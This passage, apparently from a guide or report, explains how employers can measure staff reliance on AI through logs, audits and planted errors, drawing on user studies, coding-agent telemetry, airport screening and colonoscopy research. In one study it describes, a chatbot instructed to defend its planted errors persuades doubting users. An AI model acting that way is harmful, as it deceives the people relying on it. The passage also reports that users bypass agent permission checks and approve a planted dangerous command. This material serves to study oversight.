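| Are staff cautious enough for the stakes? | Monthly cost of each kind of mistake, and the best c | Both error rates, the share of output that is wrong, and the cost of each mistake |
| Do staff know which tasks the AI is bad at? | Gap between confidence and accuracy, or the rate of checking, by kind of task | Error rates for each kind of task |
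| How far does the AI move people's estimates? | Weight of advice | First and final estimates |
| Does the AI correct people's mistakes, and does it talk them out of right answers? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | First answers, and cases known to be right or wrong |
| Should staff follow the AI more often, or in different cases? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | First answers, and many disagreements of each kind |
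| Does the human check improve the result at all? | Final results compared with those of the AI alone and of staff alone | Results for the same kind of work done all three ways |

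## Reading reliance from logs and telemetry

All of these measures depend on knowing what staff did with each AI output, and office software already records much of this automatically. These records, called *telemetry*, include edits, pastes, time spent and approvals. They don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but they show only behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several explanations.

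### What each signal may mean

The last two signals below concern AI agents, which carry out actions such as running commands or changing files instead of only producing text.

| Signal | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting long blocks of AI text | Taking the output without judging it | The person checked the text before pasting it |
| Editing after pasting | Reading and correcting the output | The edits changed the tone and left the errors |
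| Time before acceptance | Careful reading, if it is long | A phone call, or a slow reader |
| Clicking on a source or opening a file | Checking a claim | The person opened it for another reason, or didn't read it |
| Follow-up questions to the AI | Doubt about the answer | A request for different wording |
| Approving an agent's action | Agreement with the action | Habit |
| Interrupting an agent | Noticing a mistake | Impatience, or a change of plan |

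Some signals, such as approval time, can show that a review was inadequate but not that it was careful. A 300-word letter takes about a minute to read, so a claims handler who approves one eight seconds after it appears hasn't read it properly. If she approves it after six minutes, she may have checked every figure or been away from her desk.

The size of an edit can also mislead. One handler might rewrite half a letter to make it sound kinder but leave in the wrong appeal deadline, while her colleague corrects only the deadline. The colleague would look careless if edits were measured by the number of words changed.

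Comparing the AI's text with the finished text has a similar problem, because two people writing about the same thing will produce similar text anyway. Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured this similarity in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* by having 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion for some tasks but not others. They compared every answer with the suggestion, whether or not the writer had seen it. On a measure of similar meaning, answers averaged 0.68 when writers had seen the suggestion and 0.64 when they hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overlap in wording rose only from 0.093 to 0.108. An insurer's letters would probably be even more alike, since many follow a template. Welzel and Vincent call such borrowing "adoption" rather than overreliance because they did not measure whether it made the answers better or worse.

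### Five patterns in mouse and keyboard records

To find out which behaviour goes with accepting errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted them. They recorded 77 people, mostly students, who worked with a chatbot on three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

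- **Ranking:** put 15 items in order of importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong order. Participants also did the task without it.
- **Summary:** summarise a 700-word science article. The chatbot's version contained 11 errors.
- **Trip:** plan a visit to Copenhagen. The researchers prepared 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices.

The GPT-4 chatbot had instructions to defend its errors. For the summary and trip tasks, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in the finished work. For the ranking task, the score was based on how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

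A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting, mouse movements and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut these records into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network then turned each window into a set of numbers, so that an algorithm could group windows with similar sequences of actions. This produced 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 whose overreliance scores were similar in data set aside for testing. In 18 of those, overreliance was significantly high or low, and from these they described five patterns:

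| Pattern | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Not found | Scrolled through the task page and paused before turning to the chatbot |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Looked up each item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds | Read the chatbot's answer, then finished the ranking alone |
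| Moving around the text | Summary | Scrolled quickly to an obvious place and copied or pasted a long block | Clicked on particular places to type and delete |
| Hesitating before a question | Ranking | Paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote a question to the chatbot | Not found |

The last pattern is surprising because asking "But there is no air on the moon?" seems like checking. These participants did have doubts, but they took them to the chatbot that had made the error, and one reported arguing with it until "it convinced me". A manager who treated follow-up questions as a sign of care would have misjudged these nine people. The same questions might have exposed the chatbot's mistakes if it had been free to admit them, so how to interpret follow-up questions depends on the model as well as the user.

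The patterns offer ideas for signals but are not yet a test for overreliance. Of the 54 clusters Liu and colleagues kept, 36 had no significant link to high or low overreliance, and no pattern appeared in all three tasks. The main text gives no correlations between individual patterns and overreliance, and the researchers say they had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They also acknowledge that the time limit alone could have produced hurried behaviour.

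Two features of the method make the link harder to interpret. The researchers gave each participant one overreliance score per task and applied it to every window of that task, so careful and careless moments got the same score. In the trip task, pasting could also raise the score by itself, because someone who pasted in more of the chatbot's advice would usually include more of its errors, even if they were no worse at spotting them than someone who wrote a shorter plan.

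### The offloading score

Counting pastes doesn't show how much of the work a person has handed over. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate this by comparing what a person did with what the same task would have required without AI:

1. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and language models turn them into a list of steps, such as "edit the page layout".
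2. A language model identifies the steps in which the person used AI.
3. For each of those steps, the model writes out what an average person would have done to get the same result without AI.
4. The score is the share of steps saved, (m − n)/m, where n is the number of steps observed and m is the estimated number without AI.

Suppose a handler at the invented insurer takes 12 steps to produce a letter, nine by herself and three with AI. The AI summarises the claim file, drafts the letter and shortens it. The model estimates that these three tasks would have taken four, five and two steps by hand, so the whole letter would have taken 20 steps without AI (9 + 4 + 5 + 2). Her offloading score is (20 − 12)/20, or 0.40.

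If she then took four more steps to check the letter against the file, the score would be (24 − 16)/24, or 0.33. Checking lowers the score slightly, but it would be the same whether the letter was right or wrong.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who each built a small web application with AI tools of their choice. Half were given one hour and the rest four hours. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure of reliance should give higher scores in the one-hour group.

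| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code kept from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The offloading score differed significantly between the groups, but the share of AI code did not. This doesn't prove that the score is a better measure, because the share of AI code was almost three times as high in the one-hour group and might have reached significance in a larger study. Developers with one hour also used AI in 16.4% of their steps, compared with 9.7% for those with four hours (p = 0.03). This simpler measure comes from the same recordings and doesn't require guessing what anyone would have done without AI.

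Twenty developers each rated whether five of the imagined steps from their own work were reasonable alternatives, and gave about 85% of them at least three out of five. The scores also changed little when the researchers used a smaller model or reworded some of the steps. When they replaced 20% of the AI-assisted steps with the imagined human versions, the average score fell by 12.9%, but this is weaker evidence because the formula makes a fall almost inevitable. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the score against only one cause of reliance, and that the software may split work into steps inconsistently.

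A high offloading score doesn't necessarily mean overreliance. After finishing, the developers answered ten questions about how their own application worked. Those who had offloaded more tended to understand their code slightly less (correlation of −0.145). But 11 people had moderate to high offloading scores and still understood their code well. Five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described going back and forth with it over the plan. They seem to have been learning from the tool.

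Leaving these 11 people out strengthens the correlation to −0.440, and the researchers use this result to suggest a cut-off for overreliance. However, they removed the group after seeing that it didn't fit the trend, which would strengthen almost any correlation. An employer that applied such a cut-off could reprimand the staff who were learning the most.

### Logs of real conversations

Logs from everyday use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but someone has to check afterwards whether the AI was right. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this for 315 conversations that 182 university students had with GPT-4 during science, mathematics, economics and public health quizzes in autumn 2023. They used a language model to label whether the AI's answer was correct, whether it addressed the question and whether the student followed it. These labels matched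 human labels in more than 85% of the cases they checked. Teaching assistants graded the students' final answers.

| AI's answer | Conversations | Student followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Correct but off the point | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

The students followed relevant correct answers 62% of the time and wrong ones 54% of the time. In signal detection theory, that gives a d-prime of about 0.2, which means the students could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their overall rate of following the AI, 52%, would have made them look healthily sceptical.

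The researchers also tried to predict from the logs whether a student would follow the AI. Their best model used only behaviour, such as time spent and how closely a prompt resembled the quiz question. It was right for 78% of the conversations in a small test set, compared with about 52% for always guessing "followed". The model predicts whether students follow advice, good or bad, so an employer that used such a model to find careless staff would also flag people who had sensibly accepted correct answers.

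The final answers did not reliably show whether students had been right to follow the AI. Of the 131 attempts in which students followed a relevant, correct answer from the AI, 66 still ended in a wrong answer, while 17 of the 30 in which they followed a wrong one ended in a right answer. Some students presumably misapplied good advice or corrected bad advice. An analyst measuring reliance therefore has to judge the AI's output as well as the finished work.

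### Approvals and interruptions of AI agents

Coding agents produce detailed logs because they work in many small steps and often ask permission before taking one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one instruction from the user and the work that follows), compared with 5% for newer users.

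The interruptions suggest that experienced users were still paying attention, although the approvals alone could give a manager the opposite impression. Anthropic explains both trends as a change of method, in which people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the logs can't show whether they stepped in at the right moments. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the tool unreliable may also have given up before their 750th session, leaving the more satisfied users in the data.

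Other evidence suggests that people often approve actions without thinking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People may choose to focus on plans more than on individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users may also reject a plan that contains no mistakes because they want something else.

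The 97% figure doesn't show how many bad requests people approve, because most requests are probably harmless. To measure this, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with files at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a reason for employers to be wary of counting approvals as evidence of oversight,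 since the people who approve the most requests may be the least likely to notice a bad one.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, collected from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Across all the agents studied, 59% of agent-written code survived into commits, the versions that developers saved to their projects.

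These figures don't all match Anthropic's. Its February analysis found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two datasets cover different users and periods, and may count stops differently, so an employer should be wary of treating an interruption rate from someone else's data as normal.

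### What a high acceptance rate can mean

SWE-chat also shows why it is hard to interpret how much AI output people keep. Developers kept 65% of what the agent produced when it wrote practically all the code in a commit (vibe coding), and 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues say that the higher rate may reflect better output or less scrutiny. The vibe-coded commits also introduced more security problems, at 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.15. This points toward less scrutiny but doesn't settle the matter, because the projects may have differed and an automatic scanner counted the problems. Users pushed back about equally often in both cases, so pushback would not have revealed the difference.

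At the invented insurer, the same acceptance rate could come from four very different situations. In each row below, staff accept 9,500 of 10,000 drafts:

| Invented situation | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts accepted | Right drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful staff | 100 | 10 | 9,490 |
| Good model, careless staff | 100 | 95 | 9,405 |
| Poor model, careful staff | 500 | 50 | 9,450 |
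| Poor model, careless staff | 500 | 475 | 9,025 |

The number of accepted errors ranges from 10 to 475, but a dashboard would show a 95% acceptance rate in every case. The careless staff here reject one draft in 20 whether or not it is right, perhaps because they dislike its tone.

A change in the acceptance rate is easier to interpret if the insurer knows how often the model is wrong. Team A accepts 95% of right drafts and 40% of wrong ones, so when 5% of drafts are wrong, it accepts about 92% overall. If a new model halves the error rate and the team judges drafts as before, acceptance should rise to about 93.6%. Even a perfect model would raise it only to 95%. If the rate reaches 97%, staff must be judging drafts differently, either because they are reading less carefully or because the new drafts are easier to recognise as right. To find out which, the insurer would have to look at the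 wrong drafts they accept.

### Checking a signal against known outcomes

Before using a signal, an employer should check that it distinguishes accepted errors from caught ones. This requires a set of drafts that somebody has established to be right or wrong. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether opening the claim file before approving a letter is a good sign of checking. Scaled up to a full month, its test gives these results:

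| Invented insurer, per month | File opened | File not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 170 | 330 |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 35 (21%) | 165 (50%) |
| Right drafts accepted | 2,807 | 6,218 |
| Share of accepted drafts that are wrong | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The signal is informative, because staff accept half of the wrong drafts when they leave the file closed and a fifth when they open it. But more than 97% of the drafts they accept without opening the file are right, so a manager who treated each of these approvals as a mistake would nearly always be wrong. The insurer could instead use the signal to decide which letters to check more often, or to look for teams that now rarely open the file.

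The insurer should also make this comparison separately for each kind of letter. If staff open the file mainly for refusals, and errors in refusals are easy to spot, opening the file could appear to help when it makes no difference. If they open it only for their hardest cases, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

A signal that works in one set of drafts then needs a second test on new drafts, preferably handled by other people. An analyst who tries 20 useless signals should expect about one to pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. Choosing a cut-off, such as "approved in under 20 seconds", to suit the first set of drafts will also make the signal look better than it is. The insurer should repeat the test when the model or screen layout changes. If the software starts showing the relevant page of the claim file next to the draft, staff will have less reason to open the file and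 will wrongly look careless under the old signal.

If a language model labels the logs, the employer has to check the labels. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic compared a model's labels with separate telemetry. In more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code, the telemetry showed that code had changed. This confirms what kind of work took place, but not that the code worked, and Anthropic says it could not observe real-world outcomes. The insurer would also need two checks for a log entry marked "corrected the payout": one that the payout changed, and another that the new figure was right.

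### A minimal log for the insurer

The insurer can do all this without recording every keystroke. For each AI draft, its letter-writing software could store the following:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| A draft number, the kind of letter and the model version | To compare similar drafts and notice changes after an update |
| When the draft appeared, when the handler decided, and how long the draft was on screen | To find approvals too quick for anyone to have read the letter |
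| Whether the handler opened the claim file or policy before deciding | To test and then use a possible sign of checking |
| The decision: approved unchanged, approved after edits, discarded or passed to a colleague | To calculate acceptance from all drafts |
| The AI's draft and the letter sent | To see whether an edit changed the facts or only the wording |
| Whether the handler pasted in text from outside the software | To notice work that may have involved another tool |
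| Any later correction, upheld complaint or result of a quality check | To link behaviour to known outcomes |
| A code for the handler, with the list of names stored separately | To follow patterns over time without showing analysts who is who |

Many systems keep only the letter that goes out, so discarded drafts are easily lost. Without them, the insurer couldn't calculate underreliance, and the acceptance rate would be 100% by definition. The insurer should also compare the amount, deadline and policy number in the draft with those in the final letter, since an edit to one of these matters more than ten edits to the greeting.

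Complaints don't identify all the wrong letters, because a claimant who is overpaid is unlikely to complain and one who is underpaid may not know it. The insurer has to leave the outcome blank until somebody has checked the letter, since counting every letter without a complaint as correct would make careless approvals look safe.

If the insurer later uses an agent that can make payments, it should also record each proposed payment, any interruption, and whether a person or a standing rule gave approval. If the log recorded only "approved", a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had reviewed the payment. People often turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system.

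The log leaves out mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots. The insurer would need these to look for most of the patterns that Liu and colleagues found or to calculate an offloading score, but nobody has shown that the patterns or the score can identify careless approval of claims letters. Recording this extra data would also be far more intrusive and harder to justify legally.

Before relying on the log, the insurer should test it with a few staged cases. A volunteer could approve one draft immediately, leave another on screen during a coffee break, correct a payout in a third and discard a fourth. If the log records the coffee break as ten minutes of reading, the insurer needs to fix how it measures time.

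## Sampling finished work and planting known errors

A log can record every edit and approval, but someone has to compare a draft with the claim file to find out whether it was right. Checking all 10,000 of the invented insurer's monthly drafts would take 1,000 hours at six minutes each. The insurer can instead check a random sample, or put known mistakes into some drafts and count how many staff catch. A random sample contains the AI's real errors, but only a few of them. The insurer can plant as many errors as it likes, but they may differ from real ones.

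### How to run a random audit

In *workflow sampling*, an employer draws pieces of work at random and checks how staff handled the AI output in them. The insurer's audit could have six steps:

1. Define the unit of work. Here it is one AI draft and what the handler did with it, even if she discarded it. A sample of sent letters would leave out most of the errors that staff caught.
2. Group the drafts by the job of the person who handled them and by what a mistake would cost, so that the sample includes enough refusals and enough work by new staff.
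3. Let software draw drafts at random from each group after staff have finished with them. A team leader who picks them by hand may choose the tidy ones.
4. Retrieve the AI's original draft and the claim file as it stood that day. Asking the model again may produce a different letter, and a document that arrived later can make a correct draft look wrong.
5. Give both to a judge who doesn't know what the handler decided, with a written list of the faults that make a draft wrong. A judge who knows that a respected colleague approved the letter may look less hard for a mistake.
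6. Have a second judge assess some of the same drafts independently, then compare the verdicts with the handlers' decisions and the letters they sent.

The grouping in step 2 can increase the number of errors in the sample. In the earlier breakdown of the insurer's letters, 280 of the 500 wrong drafts were refusals, although refusals made up a tenth of all letters. A sample of 400 drawn at random from all letters would contain about 20 wrong drafts. If the insurer instead took 200 refusals, 100 settlement offers and 50 of each other kind, it would find about 66. This sample would be useful for studying refusals but poor for estimating a single rate for the department, because each refusal would represent five letters and each acknowledgement 100. One accepted error in an acknowledgement would therefore affect the overall rate as much as 20 in refusals.

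Agreement between judges can look better than it is. Suppose two judges assess the same 100 drafts and agree on 96 of them. Each calls six drafts wrong, but they have only four of these in common, so they agree on just half of the eight drafts that either of them faulted. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure, allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

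Two judges who each picked six drafts at random would agree about 89% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A few mistakes by a judge can badly distort the overreliance rate, because most drafts are right. If a judge wrongly faults 2% of the 380 right drafts in a sample of 400, about eight right drafts are counted as errors alongside the 20 real ones. Staff accept 95% of right drafts, so they will have accepted nearly all of these eight, and a true overreliance rate of 40% will look like 55%. A second judge should therefore review every draft that the first one faults, mixed in with some that the first one passed.

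### Too few errors to measure

Suppose the insurer spends 40 hours checking a simple random sample of 400 drafts and finds 20 wrong ones, eight of which staff had accepted. The overreliance rate is 40%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so the insurer still can't tell whether staff accept a fifth of the AI's errors or three fifths. (If the insurer repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.)

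| Wrong drafts found | Accepted | 95% interval | Random drafts to check if 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 19% to 64% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 20 (40%) | 26% to 55% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 80 (40%) | 33% to 47% | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The audit becomes less useful as the AI improves. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 400 contains about four errors. If staff accepted two of those, the confidence interval for the share of errors they accept would be 7% to 93%.

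Showing that a course has worked is even harder. If the true rate falls from 40% to 30%, two audits with 20 wrong drafts each would measure the difference with a margin of error of about 29 percentage points either way. With 200 wrong drafts in each, the margin would be about nine points, just small enough to detect the improvement.

The same audit measures other things well. It gives an estimate of between 3% and 8% for the share of drafts that are wrong. If staff rejected 19 of the 380 correct drafts, the estimate for underreliance is also between 3% and 8%. The audit also provides real examples of the AI's mistakes, which the insurer needs for its next test.

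### Planting errors

A *planted error* is a known mistake that an employer puts into AI output to see whether the user catches it. If the insurer plants 200 and staff accept 80, the interval for the acceptance rate is 33% to 47%, and nobody has to read 4,000 drafts to find the errors. Anthropic used this method when it showed paid testers a dangerous command, which most of them approved.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review laboratory studies of wrong AI answers and point out that people can reject an answer without having found a specific error. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether they had doubted or checked it. A handler might discard a planted draft because it sounds cold and never notice the wrong payout. The insurer should count a catch only if the handler corrected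 the planted error or named it as her reason for rejecting the draft.

Planted errors measure only overreliance, so the insurer still needs the random audit to estimate how many right drafts staff reject.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have long planted errors on a large scale. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the screen immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture.

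Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these false threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this as *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance instead of luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. That is enough to compare groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reliability for other numbers of images followed a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction:

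new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is the length of the new test divided by that of the old one. If the insurer planted an average of one error a month for each handler, k would be 0.12 after a year, with 12 errors per person. Assuming that a test using letters is as reliable as a baggage test of the same length, the reliability would be about 0.22, and most of the difference between two handlers' scores would be luck. The insurer could measure the department as a whole in a month, but would need more than eight years to reach 100 planted errors per handler.

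The airport's test also became less informative as scores rose. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 images per screener in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because more screeners were scoring close to full marks. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images.

Buser and colleagues checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats, roughly the gap between an average screener and one in the top sixth, had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the projected ones. One reason may be that some projected threats look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), cited by Buser and colleagues, found that screeners at an international airport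 thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. An employer can therefore use planted errors to compare teams or months, but staff who catch 90% of them may not catch 90% of real errors.

### Why people miss rare errors

People detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review. When targets are rare, people also raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there. In the terms used for the insurer's two teams, rarity moves their acceptance threshold, so they pass more images, with or without targets. Fatigue may add to this when an office worker approves letters all afternoon. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from it, according to CASRA (2018),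 a Swiss centre for research on aviation security.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some obvious remedies for missed rare targets that have failed in experiments, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. The paper's own experiments tested planted targets. In the first, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each, students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later eye-tracking experiment with two kinds of target, planting targets raised detection from 68% to 76%.

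The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O but the planted targets were all the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye movements showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, which probably explains why. A final experiment suggested that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

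The size of the effect may be quite different in an office, because reading a letter about a burst pipe is a different task from looking for a T. But the experiments give the insurer two reasons for caution. Frequent planted errors may make staff more alert than usual, so the test would underestimate normal overreliance. And if every planted error is a wrong payout, staff may learn to check payouts and overlook appeal deadlines, even as their scores improve.

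### Designing the test

The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the AI has made. Someone can take a fault from the random audit, such as an appeal deadline of 30 days where the policy allows 60, and put it into an otherwise correct draft. An invented mistake may stand out because it is implausible or worded differently from the rest of the letter. However, copying will miss the subtlest errors, because the audit contains only those its judges noticed.

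The severity of the planted errors also needs care. A misspelt street name tests little that matters to a claimant, and almost everyone would notice a payout with three extra zeros. The insurer should plant different kinds of errors that ought to stop a letter from being sent, and report the results for costly ones separately.

The insurer could give each draft a 2% chance of receiving a planted error. Each handler would then get an average of one a month, and the share of wrong drafts would rise from 5% to about 7%. A fixed quota of one per handler each month would be a mistake, because a handler who had found hers could relax until the next month. With a 2% chance per draft, more than a third of handlers get none in a given month and some get two or three, so a handler who finds one can't tell whether another is coming. At a 20% chance, almost a quarter of all drafts would be wrong, and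 staff would read them more suspiciously than they read normal work.

The insurer can check whether even the lower rate changes behaviour. It could start by planting errors for half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare how often the two halves open the claim file. If the teams with planted errors open it much more often, their results will make the department look better than it is.

Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, but not where. Airport screeners also know about the false threats. Complete secrecy would disturb people's habits less until somebody found out. Staff might then mistake the AI's real errors for planted ones and stop reporting them. Colleagues talk to each other, so a whole team should never get the same planted error.

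No planted error may reach a claimant. Whatever the handler decides, the software has to hold the letter and restore the correct text before it is sent. The hold fails if she has already read the wrong payout to the claimant over the phone or copied it into an email. The insurer should test the hold on dummy claims, leave out urgent cases, and start with letters that staff can send only through the system.

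Soon after the decision, the handler should get a private message showing her the error, then the corrected draft to review afresh. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that the threat they saw in it wasn't projected. Similarly, a handler who questions a draft and learns that it contained no planted error may conclude that it was fine. Punishing handlers for missed errors would backfire, because rejecting good drafts would become the safe choice.

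### When an audit finds no failures

Suppose the insurer's judges check a random sample of 300 sent letters and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all letters were wrong, a sample that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The insurer can therefore be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%, which allows for up to 100 bad letters a month, as many as it was sending in the original example.

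A quick rule gives the limit for any clean sample:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases checked

If 30 sampled letters are all clean, the true rate could still be as high as 10%. If 3,000 are clean, it could still be as high as 0.1%. The same rule applies to planted errors, so staff who catch all 20 may still be accepting about 15% of such errors.

This assumes that the judges catch every error, but they too are looking for rare errors in a long run of good letters and could miss some. The insurer should therefore plant some known errors in the judges' sample. If the judges find only 80% of these, the limit after 300 clean letters rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

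### Testing skills without the AI

Planted errors show how well people check the AI's work, but not whether a handler could still write a sound refusal during an outage. Her results with AI are a poor guide to that. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI help finished a game holding 27.3 of 64 discs on average, against 21.5 for people without it. But the better people did with AI, the worse they tended to do in later rounds without it (correlation of −0.31). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, likewise found that people's results with AI overstated how well they then did alone.

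Experiments have produced mixed results on whether using AI makes people worse at the task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for fraction problems later solved fewer alone, and skipped more, than people who had worked without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm and a modest benefit for less educated participants, although its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just done with AI. These experiments tested the effects of using AI in a short exercise, so they don't show whether experts lose skills they have practised for years.

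Evidence on experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

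Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues explain that the number rose because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

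*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, which did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for one of them, the average number of adenomas found per examination, which dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is in line with the main result, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The other measure is more reassuring, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

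Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which followed a Japanese centre for three years, detection without AI held steady. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

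| Doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five points, so it doesn't rule out an effect close to the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks without losing the ability to find polyps themselves. Budzyń and colleagues now describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials.

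Even a temporary habit would matter to an insurer if its system failed on a busy day. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice without it. They don't regard every lost skill as a danger. Staff may reasonably practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, provided they keep the abilities they need when the tool is missing or wrong.

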